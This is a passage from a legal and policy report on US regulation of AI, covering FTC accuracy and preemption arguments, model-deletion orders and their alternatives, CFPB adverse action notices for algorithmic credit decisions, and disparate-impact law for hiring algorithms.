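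These warnings address only part of the FTC's argument, because they disclose that a model makes mistakes but not that its developer has aimed it at something other than accuracy. ICLE's stronger argument is that none of the companies promises ideological neutrality, so the FTC would have to infer that promise from what users assume.

The FTC's examples suggest that AI companies make different promises to their users. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the agency quoted Anthropic's advertising of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" alongside xAI's slogan for Grok. Readers of Anthropic's advertisement learn that accuracy is one of several aims.

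The groups also object to the remedy. A company that has made a false claim can usually fix the problem by dropping the claim. If the claim is implicit in selling a chatbot, the developer cannot drop it and must either retrain the model or add a disclaimer that satisfies the FTC. The groups believe this turns a rule about advertising into a rule about product design.

ICLE would leave more of the problem to competition. In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot from generating images of people after a public backlash against ideologically charged false outputs. People could see what was wrong with those images, but they may never notice subtle steering, so competition works less well against it.

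### Can the FTC preempt a state law?

The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so it relies on implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption when federal law regulates a field so completely that it leaves no room for state law, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC says a state law that required an AI company to deceive its customers would "obviously" conflict with Section 5.

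That is probably true, but no one has identified such a law. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* as precedent, but that case concerned the federal Natural Gas Act, which left no room for a Michigan statute. Courts have not given Section 5 the same effect, and states have long enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside it.

A developer can also obey both the FTC Act and Colorado's law. ICLE contrasts the situation with *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing*, in which federal rules prevented makers of generic drugs from changing their labels as state law required. A developer that adjusts its model for Colorado can tell its users that it has done so. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes such disclosure as a way to comply with both laws. The FTC's fifth step therefore weakens its case for preemption.

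The FTC's best remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might argue that the law makes hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. This argument would be hard to win because courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, including consumer protection.

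The FTC cannot settle the question by issuing guidance. The Massachusetts Attorney General cites a 1986 Supreme Court decision, *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, under which an agency can preempt state law only by using authority Congress has given it. After *Loper Bright*, judges also need not defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5. In February, before the proposal came out, Jung (2026) warned in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the agency had little power to preempt state law.

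The proposal could still affect what companies do. A company sued by a state could use the FTC's reasoning in its defense. EPIC fears that the threat of a federal investigation will discourage companies from complying with state AI laws. Arnold & Porter warns that the risk extends to businesses that fine-tune another company's model, even though they may not control many of its features.

### Free speech

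Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think few people would call that consumer protection.

Their main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection and arrangement of posts as protected expression. The Court added that the government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers unbalanced. The groups argue that a developer makes similar editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should answer. ICLE agrees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, thinks state AI laws also raise free-speech problems, but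 it too urged the FTC to show restraint.

The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works for a false advertisement, but in a steering case the FTC would also have to prove that the model's answers were distorted. On a disputed subject, a judge would then have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like. The outcome is uncertain because the precedents the critics cite concern social media feeds, search results and video games, not chatbots.

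The FTC weakened its position by choosing examples from one side of a political argument, such as "equity" and "historical injustices", because courts are especially hostile to rules that single out a viewpoint. The three groups point out that a later Commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines. The FTC has also made a free speech argument against the states, writing in a footnote that a law restricting truthful speech because someone else might use it to discriminate "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". A developer could make a similar argument against the FTC.

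ICLE argues that an unfairness charge would be even harder to sustain, because the FTC would have to treat inaccurate speech as the injury. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected even a man's lie about having received the Medal of Honor.

Requiring disclosure does not remove the constitutional problem. The government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its products, but a statement that the business has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts would have a better chance in court. System prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. They already exist, so publishing them would not require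 developers to characterize their own beliefs. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some transparency of this kind. But publishing prompts would not expose the conduct in the FTC's main example, because a developer can train an aim into a model without writing it in the prompt.

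## Can a regulator order a company to delete a model?

The FTC has sometimes required a company to destroy its models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement (disgorgement means making a wrongdoer give up what it gained). Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counted at least ten such orders since 2019. Almost all were settlements, so it is uncertain whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that fought the case.

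### What companies had to destroy

For years the FTC made companies delete unlawfully gathered data but let them keep the algorithms built with it, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but neither had to give up a model. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, contrasted those cases with the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. He called its deletion terms an "important course correction", Harvard's JOLT Digest reported.

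The table lists the main orders. Lee quotes or describes most of the terms, and the definition for Mobilewalla, a data broker, comes from the FTC's *Decision and Order* in that case.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | The political consultancy's app took identifiable data from Facebook users after promising not to | "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data |
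| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos | "any models or algorithms" developed even partly with app users' biometric information |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-management app collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Models developed even partly with the children's information |
| Edmodo (2023) | The education platform collected children's data without proper notice or consent | Models, in similar terms |
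| Ring (2023) | Hundreds of employees and contractors could watch videos from customers' home cameras | Models, in similar terms |
| Rite Aid (2023) | It used facial recognition unfairly | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or part" from customers' images |
| Avast (2024) | The antivirus company's subsidiary sold records of users' browsing | Products and algorithms derived from the records |
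| Mobilewalla (2025) | It sold sensitive location data | "any model, algorithm, derived data, or other tool" developed with location data that lacked proof of consent |

Cambridge Analytica had shut down before the FTC filed its complaint, so the order had little practical effect on the company. Everalbum was still in business, under the name Paravision, and had used customers' photos to develop its own face-recognition technology.

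The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to destroy face embeddings, the strings of numbers that a system uses to represent a face, unless the person had expressly consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy every model it had developed even partly with biometric information from any user of the app. This requirement had no similar exception for consent.

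Everalbum itself certified the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. The FTC could then demand records, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers, but the deletion terms did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's servers. The company could keep material that another legal duty required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. It could also train new face-recognition models on users' photos if it first explained its purposes to them, separately from its privacy policy, and got their consent.

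Rite Aid's settlement was the first to extend deletion to third parties, according to Lee. Everalbum had not had to contact anyone who had received its models, but Rite Aid had to instruct everyone who had received its customers' images to delete the images and any models derived from them. The recipients had not signed the settlement, and Lee considers it unclear what would happen if they refused.

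Companies may have deleted few or no models under some of these orders. Lee notes that, from the WW case on, the FTC used the remedy even where it had not alleged that a company trained an algorithm on improperly gathered data. In Rite Aid's case, outside vendors had supplied the face-matching software, and the order covered only models derived from the shops' images, so the model behind the false matches may not have been deleted.

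### Orders since January 2025

The FTC made the Mobilewalla order final on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump took office (MLex, *US FTC finalizes settlement barring Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data*, 2025). Two related data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Venntel, accepted similar terms, and the final version kept the duty to delete data products (the law firm Hunton, *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data*). These appear to be the latest FTC orders that clearly require a company to destroy models.

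The best comparison is with Kochava, another company that the FTC accused of misusing location data. In May 2026 the two sides filed a *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). It would give Kochava and its subsidiary 90 days to remove anything that could identify a person from old location data, or to make the data non-sensitive, unless they had records of consent. They would also have to notify recent customers of this requirement, but they would not have to delete any model. The difference suggests a change of policy, though Kochava had been fighting the FTC in court since 2022 and may instead have bargained for better terms.

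General Motors settled with the FTC under Lina Khan over its collection and sale of drivers' data, and the FTC finalized the settlement order in January 2026. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires the company to delete much of the data, including data that algorithms derived from it. The order does not mention AI models, and it lets the company keep data needed to develop products and technology. The company must ask outside recipients to delete their copies and may not share more data with them until they confirm they received the request.

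OkCupid, a dating service, gave users' photos to a face-recognition company despite promising not to share them that way. That resembles Everalbum's conduct, but the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) only forbids OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require them to pay money, delete anything or ask the recipient to delete anything.

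On the day the FTC announced that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures". He said the FTC had not ruled out any option but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. They added that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. But in December 2025 the FTC proposed an order that would make Illuminate Education, a school-software company, delete children's data it did not need, according to Melton in *FTC Order Underscores Growing Focus on Children's Privacy*.

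### The FTC's authority after AMG Capital

The FTC can issue an administrative order requiring a company to delete a model, as it did with Everalbum, or ask a federal judge for an injunction, as it did with Rite Aid. The Justice Department took the WW case to court under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which also allows civil penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the WW settlement required both deletion and a fine.

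The FTC Act does not mention deleting models. Courts have generally let the FTC choose a remedy reasonably related to the violation, following *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). An order to delete a face-recognition model built with misused photos probably meets that standard. It would be harder to justify deleting a general-purpose model over a few misused records.

In April 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions, does not let it recover money for past violations. The FTC had long used that section to make companies repay customers or surrender profits. It can still recover money by slower routes, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The ruling therefore left an order to destroy a model as one of the few ways the FTC could take something valuable from a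 first offender.

In a review for the online law journal Jotwell, law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they had lost. The Court's decision may help explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but it cannot explain where the remedy came from. When the Court ruled, the Cambridge Analytica order was already about 17 months old, and Chopra had praised the Everalbum settlement three months before. The explanation also fits the WW and Edmodo cases poorly, because the government could collect penalties in both.

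In *The Deletion Remedy*, which Kaminski reviews, Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion is not really disgorgement. Traditional disgorgement takes away money a company has already made, while deletion requires the company to do something and affects what it can do from then on. Wilf-Townsend therefore thinks the FTC can still seek deletion as an injunction after *AMG*.

The FTC's own explanations could weaken this argument. Chopra called Everalbum's technology "the fruits of its deception", and Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair, compared deletion to taking back ill-gotten money. A company resisting deletion could quote both to show that the FTC wanted to undo a past gain, which *AMG* forbids when the gain is money. The FTC would do better to show that the model still causes harm, for example by revealing personal information or identifying people who never agreed to it.

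No appeals court appears to have settled the question. Everalbum waived judicial review when it settled, and Kaminski writes that model deletion has "only barely" entered litigation. Copyright owners have a clearer basis for requesting deletion, because the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

Deletion is also harder to reverse than most settlement terms. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, which freed the company to offer its review-writing tool again. If Rytr had deleted a model under the order, setting the order aside would not have restored it.

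### Deterrence and proportion

The case for deletion is strongest when a company expects a model to earn more than the likely fine, because it may then treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Losing the model removes much of the reason to take the data. Deletion also avoids the need to put a dollar value on the harm, a familiar difficulty in privacy law. A judge may struggle to value the harm to a person whose face a company added to a training set, but does not need that figure to order the model destroyed.

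Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that the FTC's orders amount to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company can be forced to delete a whole model because a small part of its training data was unlawful. A hypothetical example shows how much the size of that part matters.

Suppose a startup trains a face classifier on one million photos, all taken without consent, and the classifier is worth $5 million in future profits. The startup cannot afford to replace the photos with lawful ones, so all of the classifier's value depends on the unlawful data. Deleting the classifier therefore costs the startup the full $5 million it stood to gain.

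Now suppose a large developer trains a general language model on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), of which 1 billion, or 0.01 percent, come from unlawfully obtained private messages. The model is worth $2 billion. If every token contributed equally, the messages would account for $200,000 of that. Deleting the model would cost the developer less than $2 billion, because it could train a replacement on the remaining data. But if training costs $200 million, the developer would still lose 1,000 times what it gained from the messages, before counting lost sales.

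Some tokens contribute more than others, though, and the model might learn from private messages how to hold a conversation in a way it could not from ordinary web pages. If tokens from those messages were 100 times as valuable as the average token, they would account for $20 million, and the replacement would cost ten times that gain.

A loss of ten times the gain may not be excessive, because if the FTC catches one such violation in ten, a developer that expects to lose that much when caught has no financial reason to break the law. The startup faces much weaker deterrence. With the same one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss is $500,000 for a classifier worth $5 million, and it can keep whatever it earned before the order. So deletion may be too mild for a small model built entirely on unlawful data, the case it seems to fit best, and far too harsh for a large model with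 a trace of such data.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if little of it does, the court could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, what hardship each side would suffer and whether another remedy would work. Kaminski objects that this would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion would otherwise avoid. For the large model, the most direct way to measure what the messages added is to train a second model without them and compare the two, which would cost about $200 million. Experts could estimate the difference with smaller models, but each side would probably hire its own, and their estimates could conflict.

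### Supply chains and harmful uses

Lee argues that the FTC has combined two remedies under one name. Data-based deletion addresses how a company built a model, as in the Everalbum case. Use-based deletion addresses what a model does in use, whether or not the training data was lawful. Lee compares the first to taking back wrongful profits and the second to recalling a dangerous product.

A regulator can recall a product because it is dangerous, without showing that the maker did anything wrong. Recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production and refunds. A regulator that borrowed this approach for AI could start by requiring a warning or a correction and withdraw the model only if those failed. Lee notes that the European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

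Lee's other concern is that one company rarely controls a whole AI system. Suppose a developer licenses a general model to a software firm, which trains it further on hospital records and sells the result to clinics. If the firm obtained the records unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete its version and leave the original alone. If the developer's own data was unlawful, deleting the original could also disable products made by hundreds of customers who did nothing wrong. In other cases the wrongdoer hardly suffers. A shop that loses access to a vendor's face-recognition software after misusing it can buy another system the next day.

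This is a good reason for a regulator to identify who uses a model before ordering its deletion. It is a weaker objection to the FTC's actual orders, which mostly concerned companies' own consumer data and did not involve a general-purpose model that many other businesses depended on. Lee also accepts that deletion can be right if the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great.

### Alternatives to deletion

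| Remedy | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model owes most of its value to unlawful data | It can destroy a great deal of lawful work |
| Retraining without the data | The unlawful share is small and the company can identify it | A large model may cost as much to retrain as it did to train |
| Machine unlearning | The unlawful share is small and retraining costs too much | It is hard to prove that the data's influence is gone |
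| Fine | The regulator has authority to set one high enough to deter | The company keeps the model |
| Ban on use | The company built the model lawfully but uses it harmfully | Another company may use the same model in the same way |

An order to delete a model does not normally stop the company from building a lawful replacement, so deletion is often followed by retraining. Retraining without the unlawful records gives the strongest assurance that the new model has learned nothing from them, but only if the company can find them all. It may be unable to if it mixed data from many sources without recording where each piece came from.

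Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result without retraining the whole model. One method, which must be planned before training, is to divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. If a record must be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This is practical for some classifiers but awkward for a large language model, which developers normally train as a single system.

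Other methods alter a finished model. For example, the developer can train it further to make it less likely to reproduce certain messages, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. A tester then checks whether the model still responds to those messages as though it had seen them before. A model that passes may still use what it learned from the messages, even if it no longer repeats them. A filter that blocks certain answers leaves the model itself unchanged.

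Wilf-Townsend says courts should consider alternatives that include unlearning and filtering. These remedies could protect people whose data is in a large model without excessive cost, but a cheap remedy deters less. If the developer in the example could remove the messages for $50,000, it would have little reason to avoid taking them. To deter this, a regulator would need to add a fine, which the FTC can seek under COPPA but usually not for a first violation of Section 5.

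A ban on use suits a case like Rite Aid's, where the FTC objected mainly to how the company operated its system. The five-year ban probably protected shoppers more than the deletion terms did, because it also prevented Rite Aid from switching to another vendor's software.

### Published weights and copied models

Deletion works only on copies that someone can find and has a duty to destroy. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that the computer adjusts during training. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy. An FTC order generally binds the company and people who act together with it and know about the order. It usually doesn't bind a stranger who downloaded the weights a year earlier. The company could take down its own copy and stop supporting the model, but such strangers could keep using their copies.

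Even when a single known company holds the model, deletion can come very late. Clarifai, a face-recognition company that received nearly three million OkCupid photos in 2014, certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models it trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid's settlement did not require the deletion. Clarifai said it had not shared the photos with anyone else, but did not say how long it had used the models. It is unknown whether other companies hold models derived from them.

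A developer can also pass on what one model has learned by training another on its answers, a method known as distillation. The second model may never process the original data, so whether a deletion order covers it could depend on the order's wording. Everalbum had to destroy models developed "using" its users' biometric information, and its lawyers could have argued that a distilled model used only the first one's answers. The Cambridge Analytica order covered work that "originated" even partly from the data, and Rite Aid's covered models "derived" from the images. Both terms more naturally include a distilled model.

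The order against Mobilewalla covers derived data, including a model's predictions, so it might also cover a second model that the company trained on those predictions. But it applies only to tools in the company's "custody or control", so if Mobilewalla had already sold such a model, the customer could have kept it.

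## What must a lender explain when an algorithm refuses credit?

People who are refused credit can find out why, at least in outline. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give them reasons, which lenders do in an adverse action notice. The CFPB now administers Regulation B, the binding rule that sets out the details of the act's requirements.

### What the notice must contain

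A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or explain how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens a particular customer's terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant would find it puzzling.

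Some lenders use a model to screen applications and have a loan officer review the ones that pass. These lenders must give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed, so they cannot present a model's refusal as a loan officer's judgment.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score but not necessarily the lender's decision, so disclosing them alone does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

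### How the CFPB applied the duty to complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex model for credit decisions if they cannot then give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It rejected a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defense.

The CFPB made its most demanding point in a footnote about post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate after a decision how much each input contributed to it. It wrote that lenders must be able to check that these explanations are accurate, because they only approximate the model, and that this may be impossible for the least interpretable models. It did not specify how accurate an approximation has to be.

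Regulation B's sample form also made it easy for lenders to give inaccurate reasons. It lists 23 reasons for denial and has one open-ended field, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A model may rely on data that the form's drafters never considered, and a lender might then tick whichever box comes closest. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that if no box gives the true reason, they must change the form or write the reason in rather than tick the closest box.

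The circular gives two examples. If a model rejects people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender considers profession a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. The second example resembles a 2008 case in which the FTC accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used pawn shops and night clubs.

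### A worked example

Under the CFPB's commentary, lenders can use more than one method to choose the principal reasons for refusing credit. A hypothetical scoring model with four inputs shows how much the choice of method can matter.

The model awards points as follows:

- Late payments: 100 points, minus 20 for each late payment in the past two years.
- Card use: 100 points, minus 1 for each percent of the applicant's card limits in use.
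- Time in current job: 5 points a year.
- Age of oldest credit account: 4 points a year.

An applicant needs 150 points to get credit. One applicant has made two late payments (60 points), uses 70 percent of her card limits (30 points), has been in her job for two years (10 points) and opened her oldest account five years ago (20 points). Her total is 120, so the lender refuses her.

Every input contributed to a refused applicant's score, so the lender needs a way to decide which contributions were too low. One accepted method compares her points on each input with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. Another uses the average for all applicants. Under either method, the principal reasons for refusal are the inputs on which she falls furthest below the average.

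| Input | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 64 | 4 | 92 | 32 |
| Card use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 18 | None | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 152 | 32 | 200 | 80 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields card use and time in job, while the second yields late payments and card use. They differ because applicants who barely pass have usually missed payments too, so her payment record is normal for that group but poor compared with all applicants. Both notices would comply with Regulation B. A longer list would reduce the disagreement, though the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

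The choice affects what she might do next. She could get the 30 more points she needs by cutting her card use from 70 to 40 percent. If her notice listed late payments first, she might think she could only wait for them to drop out of the two-year window.

This model is simple because its points add up. In a complex model, the effect of one input can depend on another. A neural network, for example, might in effect deduct 50 points from an applicant who has both late payments and high card use, but nothing from an applicant with only one of these problems. Correcting either problem would restore all 50 points, so a method that changes one input at a time would attribute 50 points to each, or 100 in total, although the deduction was only 50.

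Many developers instead use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If late payments are added first, they have no effect, and high card use then lowers the score by 50 points. In the opposite order, high card use has no effect and late payments lower the score by 50, so each lowers it by an average of 25. If a short time in her job separately lowered her score by 40 points, it would be the main reason according to Shapley values but only the third according to the one-at-a-time method.

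The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to show that its results meet this standard, and it would still have to choose which applicants to compare the rejected applicant with.

### What applicants can learn from the reasons

The notice gives individuals a right that is rare in American law on automated decisions. A lender must give rejected borrowers its reasons without requiring them to prove that it did anything wrong, and they can sue if it withholds those reasons. In the FTC's cases, by contrast, the agency decides whom to investigate and what to ask for, and the people affected may learn little. The Fair Credit Reporting Act places a narrower duty on employers, landlords and insurers, which applies only when they rely on a consumer report. European data-protection law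 gives people a right to information about automated decisions in a wider range of settings.

US law gives a refused applicant a right to the reasons for the decision, but not to details of the model behind it. The lender does not have to disclose its formula, its cut-off or the averages it used for comparison. It also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant in the example could receive a compliant notice without learning that 40 percent card use would have been low enough, or whether the model predicts repayment well. A borrower who accepts a counteroffer at a higher interest rate generally gets no statement of reasons under the act.

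Congress expected the notices to discourage discrimination, because lenders would have to explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their credit. The CFPB's 2022 circular cites a 1976 Senate report and court decisions for these benefits, but no data on what applicants did after they received a notice. The argument that notices help applicants correct errors is stronger, because someone who has never paid late will know that "late payments" is wrong. It is less clear that a two- or three-word reason helps people improve their credit, especially when equally lawful methods can produce different reasons.

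### Chatbots, hiring scores and home valuations

The CFPB has also applied other old laws to AI. In a June 2023 report on bank chatbots, it warned that banks could break the law if a chatbot gave customers wrong information or failed to recognize when customers were invoking their rights. Under a 1978 act, for example, a bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorized transfer. If the chatbot treats the report as a general question, the bank may never start the investigation.

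In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on the background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers use to hire and promote workers. It had already begun to examine the accuracy and fairness of automated valuation models, which estimate what a home is worth (CFPB, 2022). A low estimate can lead a lender to refuse a buyer a mortgage even if the lender's own model works properly.

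### What the CFPB withdrew

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 and 2023 circulars on adverse action notices and the 2024 guidance on hiring scores. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, so it needed less guidance. And it did not think that anyone's reliance on non-binding documents justified keeping them.

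None of these reasons concerns whether the circulars interpreted the law correctly. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), a nonprofit that supports consumers' lawyers, describes the withdrawal as a pause for review. It points out that a later director could restore the documents as easily as the acting director removed them. Lawyers can still use the circulars' arguments in court.

The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official commentary, which contain most of what the circulars required. The commentary still requires reasons that match the factors the lender used, and Regulation B's appendix still warns lenders not to tick the closest box on the sample form. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's guidance on applying these rules to AI, including its examples about professions and shopping and its demand that lenders validate post-hoc explanations. A lender could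 now argue more easily that a rough approximation is accurate enough.

The notice duty also survived larger changes to Regulation B, which the CFPB published on April 22, 2026, and which took effect on July 21. The amendments removed disparate impact liability, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts the CFPB left alone. Fair-housing advocates have asked a federal court to strike down the amendments, but the notice duty should remain whatever the court decides.

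### Who is left to enforce the duty

The CFPB has much less capacity to enforce the duty than it had in 2023. The Trump administration tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the bureau's employees, and a federal judge temporarily barred the mass firings in March 2025. A year later the Justice Department submitted a plan for smaller cuts. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the administration carry it out immediately.

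Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the proposed CFPB cut at about two thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining employees. The two figures are compatible if the first is relative to the agency's size before the cuts began. In that case, about a third of the staff had already left by June.

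In July a judge approved an agreement between the CFPB and its union that paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on September 17 to advance the nomination of Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the CFPB. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the full Senate would vote. If it confirms Johnson, he will decide whether to go ahead with the layoffs.

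The FTC can still act against lenders that are not banks, and federal banking regulators have exclusive authority over banks with $10 billion or less in assets. State attorneys general can enforce federal consumer-finance law, and applicants can sue. But an applicant cannot easily tell when a plausible reason for refusal is false. Checking requires comparing the notices with the model's inputs and scores, which the CFPB's examiners could do at the largest banks without waiting for a complaint.

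## Can regulators act when an algorithm disadvantages a group without intent?

The CFPB and other federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact, although the doctrine suits algorithms better than most other doctrines that predate AI. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act still allow disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs and states can bring cases that federal agencies no longer will.

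### Why disparate impact suits algorithms

A disparate-treatment case depends on intent, which a model doesn't have. An investigator can look for intent in the people who built or bought the model, but may find that they only wanted to fill vacancies quickly. In a disparate-impact case, the investigator doesn't have to show intent and can look instead at the model's results and the employer's reasons for using it.

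A model can produce unequal results even when race and sex are removed from its data. Suppose a model without data on sex rejects every applicant whose work history has a gap of more than a year and passes everyone else. If 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have such a gap, the model passes 90 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women. The gap acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for sex. This proxy is easy to spot, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak proxies, and removing any one of them may change little.

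### How a Title VII case works

*Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's former guidance on AI and Title VII, gives the example of an algorithm that scores a personality test taken by 80 white and 40 Black applicants. The algorithm advances 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants. A disparate-impact case over this test would have up to three steps.

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. They normally have to isolate the part of the hiring process responsible. If the parts cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, which could help plaintiffs who are challenging a model whose inputs interact.
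2. The employer must then prove that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might do this with a validation study, for example by comparing employees' scores with their later performance. In the EEOC's view, the test had to measure skills for the particular job, not general ability.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

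The third step may be easier to meet for an algorithm than for a written exam. Writing a second exam is expensive, but a developer often trains many versions of a model before choosing one. Suppose another version predicted performance equally well and advanced 42 white and 18 Black applicants. The employer would still interview 60 people and have little reason to prefer the first version. The EEOC warned that an employer could be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development.

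An employer has less freedom to discard a test's results once people have taken it. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer is therefore much safer testing a model for disparate impact before using it on real applicants.

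### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter at the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. A result below four fifths, or 80 percent, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

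In the EEOC's example, the selection rate is 60 percent for white applicants (48 of 80) and 30 percent for Black applicants (12 of 40). The Black applicants' rate is 50 percent of the white applicants' rate, well below the threshold.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it leaves out a good deal. The table compares the EEOC's example with three hypothetical ones.

| Case | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
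|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC's example | 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 50% | Whether the test predicts job performance |
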